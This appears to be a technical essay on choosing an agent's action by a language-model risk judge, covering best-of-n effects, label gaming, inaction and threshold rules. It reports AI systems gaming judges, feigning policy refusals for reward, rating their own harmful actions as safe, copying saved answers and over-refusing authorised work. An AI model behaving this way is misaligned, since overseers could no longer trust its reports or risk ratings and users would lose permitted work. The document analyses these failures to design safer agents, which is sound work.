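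Changing a reward model's input can also cause the decline. Gui and colleagues used a model called Tulu to score 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. There was no clear decline when Tulu was given both the question and the answer, but when it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6.0 points. The missing question may not be the cause, since hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline. An implementer who changes a risk judge's prompt should therefore retest the judge with the number of candidates the agent will use.

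### Pessimism about unfamiliar candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how drawing more samples improves coverage but also makes the generator more likely to produce a response that the reward model badly overrates. They construct a case in which best-of-n falls short of the best achievable reward by at least about 0.17 · ε · √n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore doubles the guaranteed shortfall. This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict what a typical judge will do.

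Their remedy is pessimism, which means trusting high scores less where the reward model is likely to be wrong. According to Yu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues' method keeps the selected responses close to the generator's usual output and guarantees that more samples don't make results worse. Yu and colleagues consider it too cautious in practice because it penalises all unusual responses equally, including good ones.

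Yu and colleagues instead subtract a separate penalty from each response's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts less accurately on unusual responses, and the size of its error is the penalty. This reduced the decline in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. On the grade-school problems, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1% with 512 responses, so including the reward model's score made the choices worse.

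The equivalent for risk is to add a penalty to the label of any candidate unlike those on which the implementer has tested the judge. This would count against plan D if scripts were rare in the tests. It wouldn't help if the judge mistakenly labelled a plain command to delete backups as low risk, because such commands are common. It could also steer the agent away from safe but unusual commands, which language-model judges already tend to flag.

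### Choosing n

The most direct method is to measure H(n) on candidates with known outcomes. An implementer can sample K candidates for one situation, have the judge label them, and run each in a disposable copy of the environment. After sorting them from the highest label to the lowest, let hⱼ be 1 if the j-th candidate did harm and 0 if not, with tied candidates given their group's average. The estimated chance of harm when choosing from n of these K candidates is

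Ĥ(n) = Σⱼ hⱼ · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the j-th candidate has the lowest label among n drawn without replacement. Averaging Ĥ(n) over many situations gives the whole curve from n = 1 to n = K without further sampling, so the implementer doesn't need to assume that it has only one turning point.

For the five disk-space plans, using the true chances of harm, Ĥ(n) is 11.6% with one plan sampled, 5.0% with two and 5.4% with three or more. Two is best because the agent sometimes samples only C and E, and then it runs C. C is labelled medium but has a 2% chance of harm, while the three plans labelled low average 5.4%. With three or more, at least one plan is always labelled low, so the agent never runs C and may run D.

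Differences between neighbouring values of n are often small enough to be due to chance. Gui and colleagues chose a cap on n using half of their data and measured its effect on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six with bad top scores. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as a measure based on the top scores alone, so implementers who have only ranking data can use it to judge whether a cap is likely to help.

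The results can't be reliably extended to values of n larger than K. If the judge is wrong only about the safest-looking fraction δ of candidates, the error can change the chance of harm by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.1%, this limit is 0.8 percentage points for eight candidates and 9.5 points for 100. A small n therefore limits the harm from errors that testing has missed, although even 0.8 points is too much when an action could destroy the only copy of a user's files.

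Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop sampling early that doesn't require known outcomes. They fit two normal distributions to the scores, assume that the better-scoring group is the correct one, and calculate n* from the fitted values. The scores alone can't confirm that assumption. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the spread of the top scores predicted poorly where a cap would help. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also uses the distribution of scores, but to decide how pessimistic to be. Both methods might help when outcomes are unavailable, but they can't detect a false low label because they rely on the scores.

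Once H(n) levels off, a better judge helps more than extra candidates. In the two-label example, going from five candidates to an unlimited number reduces the chance of harm by only 0.04 percentage points. Halving the share of harmful candidates that the judge labels low, from 15% to 7.5%, cuts the chance of harm with unlimited candidates from 2.0% to 1.0%.

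## How the risk label can be gamed

Gaming is any process, intentional or not, that lowers a candidate's risk label without lowering its true risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an optimiser doesn't have to represent the scorer's weakness, because keeping the outputs that score well is enough to concentrate on the scorer's mistakes.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest risk rating favors actions whose risk the judge has underestimated. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs on a small scale even when the errors arise by chance. It can get worse when developers train the generator on the judge's choices, when one model both proposes and judges actions, or when the judge rates a plan's wording, because each of these can make such errors more common.

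### Training the generator on the label

A developer may want to fine-tune the generator on the actions an agent has chosen under the lowest-risk rule. Suppose a developer does this with the five disk-space plans, using five draws per choice and breaking ties by usefulness, and that the retrained generator reproduces the mix of chosen plans exactly.

| Generator | Candidates that are plan D | Candidates labelled low | Chance of harm from one random candidate |
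|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% | 11.6% |
| After one round | 67% | 99% | 10.4% |
| After two rounds | 99.6% | almost 100% | 14.9% |

After two rounds, the labels look nearly perfect, but the generator is more dangerous than it was at the start. If ties were broken at random, retraining would bring A, B and D to about a third of the candidates each and lower the chance of harm to about 5.4%, although D would still become more common than before.

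*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns of this drift and gives the example of a scorer that prefers long answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on responses picked by a separate reward model made some starting models more misaligned and others less.

A developer can also use the label directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school maths this way. A fixed language-model judge received each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how 150 training steps changed the smaller model's answers on 200 new problems.

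| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| No judge, reward for correct answers | – | 33% → 32% |

The last row is a control that uses a perfect reward. The smaller model gained nothing measurable even from that, so the judges didn't cause its lack of improvement, but they probably caused the large drops. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points from the perfect reward and at most 3.7 from any judge. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent. In one, every step was right except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The equivalent for a risk judge would be a sensible-looking plan with one dangerous command at the end.

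Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's errors a model learns first. They predict it from

exposure = (how often the generator produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

Suppose 5% of candidates run a harmful script and the judge labels 30% of those low-risk, while 0.1% are disguised deletions and the judge labels 90% of those low-risk. The mislabelled scripts then make up 1.5% of all candidates, and the mislabelled deletions make up 0.09%. Training would therefore probably reinforce the scripts first, even though the judge is worse at recognising the deletions.

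Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against seven judges in 36 runs. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 runs, and the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest rate of wrongful acceptance in only six of those runs. In four further runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and the model exploited another each time. But the patterns were mostly empty or meaningless answers, which the model produced so rarely on its own that the experimenters had to plant them through earlier fine-tuning. In control runs without planting, the model did not exploit its judge within 300 steps.

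Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in a group of sampled answers and so has more influence on training. A generator trained on risk labels might likewise start gaming them in situations where honest plans are rarely labeled "low".

A stronger judge helps, but it isn't a complete defence. In *RLSR* (2025), models quickly learned to exploit small judges but largely failed to exploit GPT-4o. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a small judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy and declare the refusal appropriate, and its outputs also scored highly with two much stronger judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred its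 answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Approval from a second judge is therefore weak evidence that a trained generator hasn't gamed the first.

The direct countermeasure is to keep the label out of training, both as a reward and as a way of choosing examples. Sun and colleagues use their judge to guide the agent during a task but fine-tune only on attempts verified against real results. The fine-tuned agent, running without the judge, beat ordinary self-training by 2.2 to 2.6 points in three kinds of task. For safety, developers would have to check for damage as well as success, since an agent can complete a task and delete the backups on the way. If a developer does train on the label, the judge's test accuracy offers little reassurance. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found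 that accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well a judge will hold up, and that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

### Letting a model judge its own candidates

Using one model as both generator and judge means the implementer doesn't have to run a second one, but the judge lacks any knowledge the generator lacked. If the model doesn't know that the cleanup script empties the backup folder, it may both propose D and label it low-risk.

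*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests self-judging without any training. An 8-billion-parameter model judged its own answers to 30 competition maths problems, with 16 candidates for each. The share of selected answers that the judge passed was 34.8 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. In a separate coding test, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 widened this gap from 20 to 58.8 points, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

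An action's position in the conversation can also bias its risk rating. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate identical actions in different positions. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn, or in the same response as the rating, than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Just telling the model that it had written the action typically changed the rating by less than half a point out of ten.

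This bias was stronger for bad actions, so it can change which candidate wins. When a model rated its own code patches, the chance that it scored a working patch above a broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the documents itself. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

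Tests on fixed examples can miss the effect, because it was much weaker for code that another model had written. Implementers who use self-judging should therefore test the judge on candidates it generated itself, and ask for each label in a new conversation that omits the turn where the model proposed the action.

A new conversation doesn't supply missing knowledge, so a separate judge is safer still, preferably one from a different model family. The evidence for this is harder to interpret than it looks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent self-preference is just poor judgment on hard questions, and that researchers should check whether the judge also favours equally bad answers from a similar model. Kang and colleagues got a large gain from a separate judge, but that judge was also much stronger, so the result doesn't show how much using a separate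 model helps. Different models can also share biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched that model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same samples didn't.

### Rating the wording of a plan

If the judge reads only descriptions of the candidate actions, a vague plan can get a lower risk label than a precise one that does the same thing. For example, "delete old backups" contains an alarming word, but "run the cleanup script" doesn't, even if the script deletes the same backups. A generator that tends to write vaguely will then have its plans chosen more often, even without any training.

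Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects didn't change.

The countermeasure is to judge the exact action, which for D means the script's contents, with any wildcards expanded. The agent must then run the same version the judge read, which the code can check by comparing checksums. If the judge can't tell what a plan would do, the implementer can treat the label as missing instead of accepting a "low" based on the plan's name.

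Candidates can also contain text about themselves, such as a comment in the script that calls it safe. The judge should treat this text as data to assess, not as an instruction or as evidence. Asking for this in the prompt may not be enough. Liu and colleagues included a rule and formatting safeguards against score-seeking outputs in their judges' prompt, but training still produced the invented usage policies. Removing comments and explanations before judging is more dependable, as long as the code that will run stays intact. Sun and colleagues show their judge the agent's reasoning along with the action. This makes sense for rating progress, but when the judge rates risk, a persuasive explanation could lower the label.

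The agent also shouldn't be able to read the judge's prompt or past verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports early test runs in which agents found saved results containing the expected answers and copied them. Those runs scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs.

### Rewriting a plan until its label falls

The pure rule discards losing candidates without giving the generator any feedback. Some implementers will instead return the judge's objection and ask for a new plan. The generator can then make the plan safer or describe it differently, and either change may lower the risk label.

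This is a form of in-context reward hacking, in which a model uses repeated feedback during a task to raise a measurable score and causes harmful side effects, without any change to its weights. Pan, Jones and colleagues described it in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). According to Wan and colleagues, that study found that GPT-4 wrote more toxic tweets as it revised them for engagement, and that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar result, in which a judge's scores kept rising over repeated revisions while true quality fell.

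Wan and colleagues designed LCO to reduce such side effects. Before the task starts, the model lists three to five safety constraints, which the system adds to the instructions. At each step, the model samples several candidate actions, five by default, and GPT-4o rates them. The model then merges pairs of highly rated actions into new ones and replaces poorly rated actions with ones that use a different tool. From this enlarged set, GPT-4o picks the action that best combines safety and effectiveness. If all the actions are significantly unsafe, it returns −1 and the task halts.

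LCO was tested on ToolEmu, a set of risky tasks with simulated tools. Each table cell shows the result without LCO, then with it. Side effects include failed attempts to get around a protection.

| Model | Runs with harmful side effects | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% → 7.0% | 6.24 → 6.24 |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% → 7.0% | 7.57 → 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% → 4.2% | 6.69 → 7.06 |
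| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1% → 6.3% | 6.22 → 6.36 |

These are large reductions, but the exact figures are doubtful. The main table gives 6.99% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the paper's test of LCO's separate parts gives 2.08% for GPT-3.5 and 0.69% for GPT-4 with the same method. The percentages imply about 144 tasks, so GPT-4 had ten bad runs according to the main table and one according to the other test.

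Closely related models also chose the actions (GPT-4o) and looked for side effects (GPT-4), so a harm that both tend to miss would lower the measured rate of side effects without making anyone safer. When Wan and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human annotations, it chose the right action 92.5% of the time, but this doesn't validate GPT-4's detection of side effects. The problem is more direct in the tweet experiment, where the same toxicity scorer rated the candidates and measured the result. By that scorer's ratings, the share of GPT-4 runs with rising toxicity fell from 76.0% to 36.7%.

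The helpfulness scores don't measure completed tasks either. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that stops for a well-explained safety reason can receive full marks, so stopping may barely lower its score.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing among candidates. In a separate test, LCO cut side effects from 18.8% to 8.6% with a single initial candidate. The rate fell to 4.35% with three candidates and 4.29% with five, while token use rose from about 2,000 per task with one candidate to 6,800 with five. For GPT-3.5, a simple prompt that put safety first matched LCO's 6.99% side-effect rate in the main table and scored 8.41 for helpfulness.

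### Checking chosen actions against outcomes

An audit of real outcomes can reveal gaming by any of these routes, because it doesn't depend on the label. The implementer records what each executed action did and compares the rate of harm with the rate found in testing. If low-labelled actions did harm 2% of the time in testing, about 10 of 500 such actions should do harm in use, and 25 would be far too many to explain by chance. Another warning sign is a growing share of candidates labelled low with no fall in harm per action.

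The audit should cover the actions the agent chose. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a case where a judge overrates outputs that the original model rarely produces. Samples from a model optimised against the judge expose this error, which ordinary samples miss. In the opposite case, the judge underrates typical outputs, so optimisation makes the model produce fewer of them and its samples are less likely to reveal the error. The audit should therefore also include some rejected candidates, run in a disposable copy as for recalibration.

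If the audit leads to a new judge prompt, the implementer needs fresh cases to test it on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

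## Inaction, least-bad choices and risk that builds up over steps

Even if the judge gave the exact chance that each candidate would do damage when run, an agent following the lowest-risk rule could fail, because the rule ignores whether the task gets done, always runs one of the candidates, and looks only one step ahead.

### Drift towards inaction

On the disk-space task, a perfect judge rates plan A, listing the large files, as the least risky. The agent runs it, the disk is still full, and at the next turn the judge rates listing as the least risky again. Drawing more candidates makes the agent more likely to stall in this way. If the generator proposes the five plans with equal probability, an agent that runs one random plan does something other than list files 80% of the time. With a perfect judge, this falls to 33% for five candidates and 1.2% for twenty.

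Inaction can also be harmful. Suppose a database on the full disk has a 10% chance of losing data tonight unless the agent frees some space. A judge that considers only what each command might damage rates A at 0.1% and plan B, deleting old temporary files, at 1%. But if the agent lists the files and stops, the chance of harm is about 10.1%, so B is much safer. To get this right, the label has to cover both parts of the risk:

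risk of an action = harm it causes + harm it fails to prevent

The second part depends on what the agent does next. Listing the files once and then running B adds almost no risk, while listing them until midnight adds the full 10%. If the judge scores each turn on the assumption that the agent will act on the next one, listing always looks low-risk and the agent never acts. A limit on consecutive read-only turns is cruder, but it doesn't rely on that assumption.

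If a full disk is only a nuisance, doing nothing just leaves the task unfinished, and a separate usefulness score represents that better than a risk label.

### Tests of safety and usefulness together

An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful actions. Several recent tests therefore pair each dangerous task with a similar one in which the agent should act.

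In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow, varying how risky the task looked and whether the agent had permission. They tested 14 models and three agent frameworks on 1,000 of these sets of four. The table shows some of the results for the two misleading versions.

| Model | Risky-looking but authorised: completed | Routine-looking but unauthorised: handled safely |
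|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen models show a clear trade-off between safety and task completion, but Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorised tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of authorised tasks when it ran inside OpenClaw, a framework that pushes the agent to keep using its tools until the task is done, and its safety score didn't change.

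Yang and colleagues count a failure as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step when a safe action could still have led to completion. Ordinary mistakes also lower the completion rates in the table, so those rates don't measure excessive caution alone.

They also trained a small module that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, using information from earlier in the run. Across ten configurations, it raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points on average and safety on the unauthorised ones by 5.4 points. None of these agents ranked candidate actions by risk. But if a model this cautious about risky-looking work served as the judge, it would probably rate many authorised actions as dangerous, adding to the rule's existing tendency towards inaction.

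*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations where a user tried to get them to break a policy, and in matched versions where the policy allowed the request. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 4% of the adversarial runs and completed 74% of the permitted ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 7% and 98%. Mistral Large 3 acted unsafely in 58% of adversarial runs and wrongly refused in 32% of permitted ones. These figures are preliminary and may contain errors. For example, Llama's completion and over-refusal rates on the permitted runs add up to 107%, although each run should have only one outcome.

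Training can shift this balance. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write a plan, check its safety if necessary, and then either act or refuse. The models could choose refusal as an action, just as they could choose a tool call. The table shows results before and after training. A direct injection is a malicious instruction inserted into the user's prompt.

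| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused | Direct injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% | 19% → 28% |

Phi-4 began as the most cautious of the three models and became less cautious with training, while the other two became more cautious. Direct injections succeeded against Phi-4 nine percentage points more often after training, and indirect ones, planted in tool results, eleven points more often, although Agarwal and colleagues call its safety losses small. The training mostly made Phi-4 more useful but less safe. Qwen3 became safer, and in a separate test the share of harmless tasks it completed rose from 44% to 85%, largely because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning.

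A single measure can cover both goals by counting only the runs in which the agent did what the user wanted and broke no rule. An agent that only ever listed files would score zero. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, report this measure for Fo, their company's assistant, on tasks that tempt it to overstep. Fo succeeded in 85% of runs, compared with 81% without its guardrails and 48–66% for three models with only basic instructions. Fo's guardrails often hold a message until the user approves it, which helps explain why they reduced violations without reducing how many errands Fo completed.

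Filters can also improve safety with little loss of usefulness. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that checks each action before it runs. The model cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% and lowered usefulness by 2.8 points. A filter leaves the agent free to choose among the actions that pass, whereas the lowest-risk rule favours caution in every choice, including choices between acceptable actions.

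### When every candidate is unacceptable

The lowest-risk rule runs one of the candidates even when all of them would destroy the user's backups. LCO halts in that case, which requires its judge to decide whether a candidate is acceptable as well as whether it is better than the others.

Reward models usually learn only the second kind of judgment, because annotators pick the better of two responses even when both are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option that lets the annotator reject every response. Their model gives each response i a score Rᵢ, measured relative to rejection, and the probability that the annotator picks it is

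P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ))

The 1 represents the outside option, whose score is fixed at zero. A positive score means the response is better than nothing. Suppose one pair of responses scores 1 and −1, and another scores −2 and −4. In a forced choice, annotators would prefer the first response 88% of the time in both pairs, so the data couldn't distinguish the two pairs. If annotators could also choose the outside option, they would reject both responses 24% of the time in the first pair and 87% of the time in the second.

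The winning response can score above zero and still be unacceptable, which Rho and Lee call a false acceptance. On hard prompts, where good responses are rare, each extra sample is another chance to draw a bad response that the model overrates. If all the responses are bad and the model wrongly gives 5% of them a positive score, the chance of a false acceptance is 5% with one sample, 34% with eight and 81% with 32.

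In the paper's experiment, a small language model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the annotators, treating positive completions as acceptable. Random noise made the classifier's choices less consistent, as human choices would be. Under ordinary best-of-n, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved. The paper gives the test size as 1,000 prompts, but the counts in its results add up to 2,000.

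With 32 samples, another 177 bad responses won with a score below zero, which marks them as unacceptable, so they aren't counted among the 210 false acceptances. The pure rule, which always returns the winner, would have returned these too, for a total of 387 bad responses.

Rho and Lee's remedy is to draw candidates in batches and stop as soon as one is good enough:

1. Draw a batch, such as 16 responses, and score them.
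2. Compare the best score so far with a threshold for the number drawn.
3. If it exceeds the threshold, return that response. Otherwise, draw another batch.
4. If the budget runs out, return nothing. (The implementer can also choose to return the best response found.)

The threshold rises with the number of samples to offset the extra chances of a false acceptance. To set it, Rho and Lee drew 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and kept the prompts where acceptable responses appeared to be rare. If F(r) is the share of responses to these hard prompts that score at or below r, the threshold for N samples, τ_N, satisfies

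F(τ_N)ᴺ = F(0)

The best of N responses to a hard prompt then has the same chance of passing as a single response has of scoring above zero. The threshold was 0.260 for four samples, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32. The procedure checks after every batch, which gives a prompt several chances to pass, so the overall pass rate can be higher than the formula implies. The reward model also determines which prompts count as hard, so the calibration may leave out prompts whose responses the model badly overrates.

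With two batches of 16, this procedure cut false acceptances from 210 to 63. It also rejected 884 of the 2,000 results, including 548 that were acceptable, and the pass rate for acceptable responses fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Stopping at any score above zero was 22% faster than always drawing 32 samples but produced 225 false acceptances, so the drop in false acceptances came from the higher thresholds.

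This experiment measured the quality of text, not harm. The equivalent for an agent would be to ask annotators whether they would run any of the proposed actions. Their answers should depend on how bad it would be to do nothing, because someone whose database is about to fail will accept a riskier plan than someone who only wants to tidy a disk. The zero point of the score would then reflect how bad inaction is in each situation.

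### Small risks over many steps

If each step has an independent chance p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

With p = 0.5% and T = 60, the total chance is 26%. To keep the total below 1% over 60 steps, the agent would need to keep the chance at each step below about 0.017%. These figures assume the steps are independent, but even if they aren't, the total can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 30% here.

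The risk from inaction also adds up over repeated steps. If each listing of the files independently carries a 0.1% risk of harm, an agent that lists them 60 times has a 5.8% chance of doing harm. Running B once has a 1% chance of doing harm and frees some space.

In the tests by Asif and colleagues, the share of runs in which GPT-4o acted unsafely rose from 5% with one turn to 11% with four, 17% with eight and 22% over the full conversation. Independent risks of 5% per turn would have given 19% after four turns and 34% after eight. The slower growth suggests that the risk was concentrated in some scenarios. The user also adapted to the agent's replies, and without this adaptation GPT-4o's final rate was 11%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which also tests agents against an attacker, raising the limit from four turns to ten on the same 180 scenarios increased unsafe outcomes from 43.3%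 to 49.4%.

Some steps are also harmful only in combination. Suppose an agent moves old backups into the temporary folder to make room on another disk, and later deletes the old temporary files. The move destroys nothing and the deletion looks routine, but together they erase the backups. A judge can catch this at the second step only if it reads the history as well as the current command. *AgentTrust* notes that most guardrails in production check one call at a time.

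Even when the judge knows the history, the safest next step can leave the agent in a worse position. Suppose the disk is filling up quickly. Compressing the logs now has a 2% chance of harm and solves the problem. Listing the files has only a 0.1% chance of harm, but by the next turn there won't be enough free space to write the compressed files. The only option left will be the cleanup script, which has a 15% chance of harm. The lowest-risk rule picks listing, for a total risk of 15.1%.

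The remedy is to include later harm in the label, as Srinivasan and colleagues do with their safety critic. Listing would then get a label of 15.1%, and the agent would compress the logs. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail that predicts how a run will develop, scores immediate danger separately from risk accumulated over the run. Later harm is harder to judge, though, because it depends on what the agent will do next. Zhao and colleagues found that several models missed many more risky actions when predicting ahead.

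### Step labels, plan labels and running totals

An implementer can have the judge label each step, label a whole plan in advance, or keep a running total of the risk so far. Suppose the agent can free space on the disk with one action that has a 2% chance of harm, or with ten small actions that each have an independent 0.5% chance.

- With step labels, the agent starts on the ten-step plan because 0.5% is less than 2%. If it finishes, the total risk is 4.9%.
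- With plan labels, the judge compares 4.9% with 2%, and the agent takes the single action.
- With a running total and a limit of 3%, the agent starts on the ten-step plan and has to stop after six steps. The disk may still be full, and a half-finished plan can be dangerous if, for example, the agent has moved some of the backups but not recorded where.

Plan labels give the best choice here, and they can also catch risky combinations of actions, such as moving the backups and then clearing the temporary folder. But an agent often can't say in advance what it will do. If it plans to delete whatever is in the largest folder, the risk is unclear until it knows which folder that is. The label needs updating whenever a result changes the plan, and the judge has to check that each action matches the plan it approved.

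The order of events also matters when comparing whole runs. An agent that follows a malicious instruction and stops just in time may end up in the same state as one that refused immediately, although it came much closer to doing harm. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues trained their models on comparisons between pairs of complete runs. When they scored each run separately, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks rather than 87%, and direct injections succeeded 51% of the time rather than 42%. Both versions judged finished runs, so the result supports comparing runs in pairs but doesn't show that plan labels work better than step labels.

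A running total of risk requires numerical labels, because code can't add up words such as "low" and "medium". The numbers must also be calibrated, because if a judge understates every risk tenfold, a limit of 3% actually allows about 30%.

Pan and colleagues give their agent one risk budget for the whole task. They subtract each step's risk from the budget and check the next step against what is left. Removing the budget constraint weakened their method more than removing any other part. With GPT-5.2, direct injections succeeded 81% of the time without the constraint and 48% with it. But this test removed the limit instead of replacing it with a separate limit for each step, so it doesn't show how much sharing the budget across steps helps. Small budgets also blocked harmless steps.

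Some running totals of risk fade over time. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, multiplies a session's risk score by 0.7 each turn unless certain warning signals have appeared. After five turns of decay, about 17% of an earlier score remains. Decay makes sense for suspicion about a user's intentions, but the chance that an earlier deletion destroyed something important doesn't shrink with time.

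Risk can also build up across separate agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for an owner who could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in total. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, it was 48 times the limit. A shared budget that charged each order for the loss likely to remain after any refund kept the exposure within the limit in all 300 runs.

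That result depends on correct charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the price alert also made refunds smaller, the agents exceeded it in 59% of runs, because the charges didn't account for one event making every order worse.

A shared budget can also bring back inaction. Once the agents had used it up, even routine orders had to wait until it was renewed. One rogue workflow could use up the budget, and a normal one could then complete only 48% of its work. Capping the rogue workflow at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.

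## Thresholds, filters and weighted scores compared

The lowest-risk rule gives no credit to a plan for getting the task done, so implementers often combine the risk label with a threshold, a usefulness score or both. Let rᵢ be candidate i's risk label, uᵢ its usefulness and t the highest label the agent accepts. Five rules cover most of the options:

- **Lowest label:** run the candidate with the smallest rᵢ.
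- **First under a threshold:** draw candidates one at a time and run the first with rᵢ ≤ t.
- **Random accepted:** draw n candidates, discard those with rᵢ > t and run one of the rest at random.
- **Threshold, then most useful:** discard the same candidates and run the one with the highest uᵢ.
- **Weighted score:** run the candidate with the highest uᵢ − w·rᵢ, where w is the price of risk in units of usefulness.

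Only the three rules with a threshold can end up running nothing.

### Five rules on five plans

The table shows the results of applying each rule to the disk-space plans in random order. The threshold accepts only plans rated "low" risk, ties are broken at random, and the weighted score deducts 0.2 for "medium" risk and 0.4 for "high".

| Rule | Plan run | True chance of harm | Usefulness | What the judge has to get right |
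|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest label | A, B or D | 5.4% | 0.63 | The order of the risks |
| First under a threshold | A, B or D | 5.4% | 0.63 | Which risks are above the threshold |
| Random accepted | A, B or D | 5.4% | 0.63 | Which risks are above the threshold |
| Threshold, then most useful | D | 15% | 0.9 | Which risks are above the threshold |
| Weighted score | D | 15% | 0.9 | The size of each risk relative to usefulness |

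"Threshold, then most useful" picks D, the cleanup script that the judge mislabelled. The weighted score also picks D, unless the deduction per level falls below 0.05, in which case the agent deletes the backups. Changing the weight can't move A or B ahead of D, because all three have the same label. Taking the first accepted plan is as safe as choosing at random among all the accepted ones, and the judge reads only 1.5 plans on average instead of five.

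The comparison changes if the judge gives percentages. The next table uses a threshold of 2% and a weight of 10, so one harm counts as ten times as bad as a fully useful plan is good.

| Rule | Accurate risks | Every risk understated tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest label | A, 0.1% harm | A, 0.1% harm |
| First under a threshold, or random accepted | A, B or C, 1.0% harm | A, B, C or D, 4.5% harm |
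| Threshold, then most useful | B, 1% harm | D, 15% harm |
| Weighted score | B, 1% harm | B, 1% harm |

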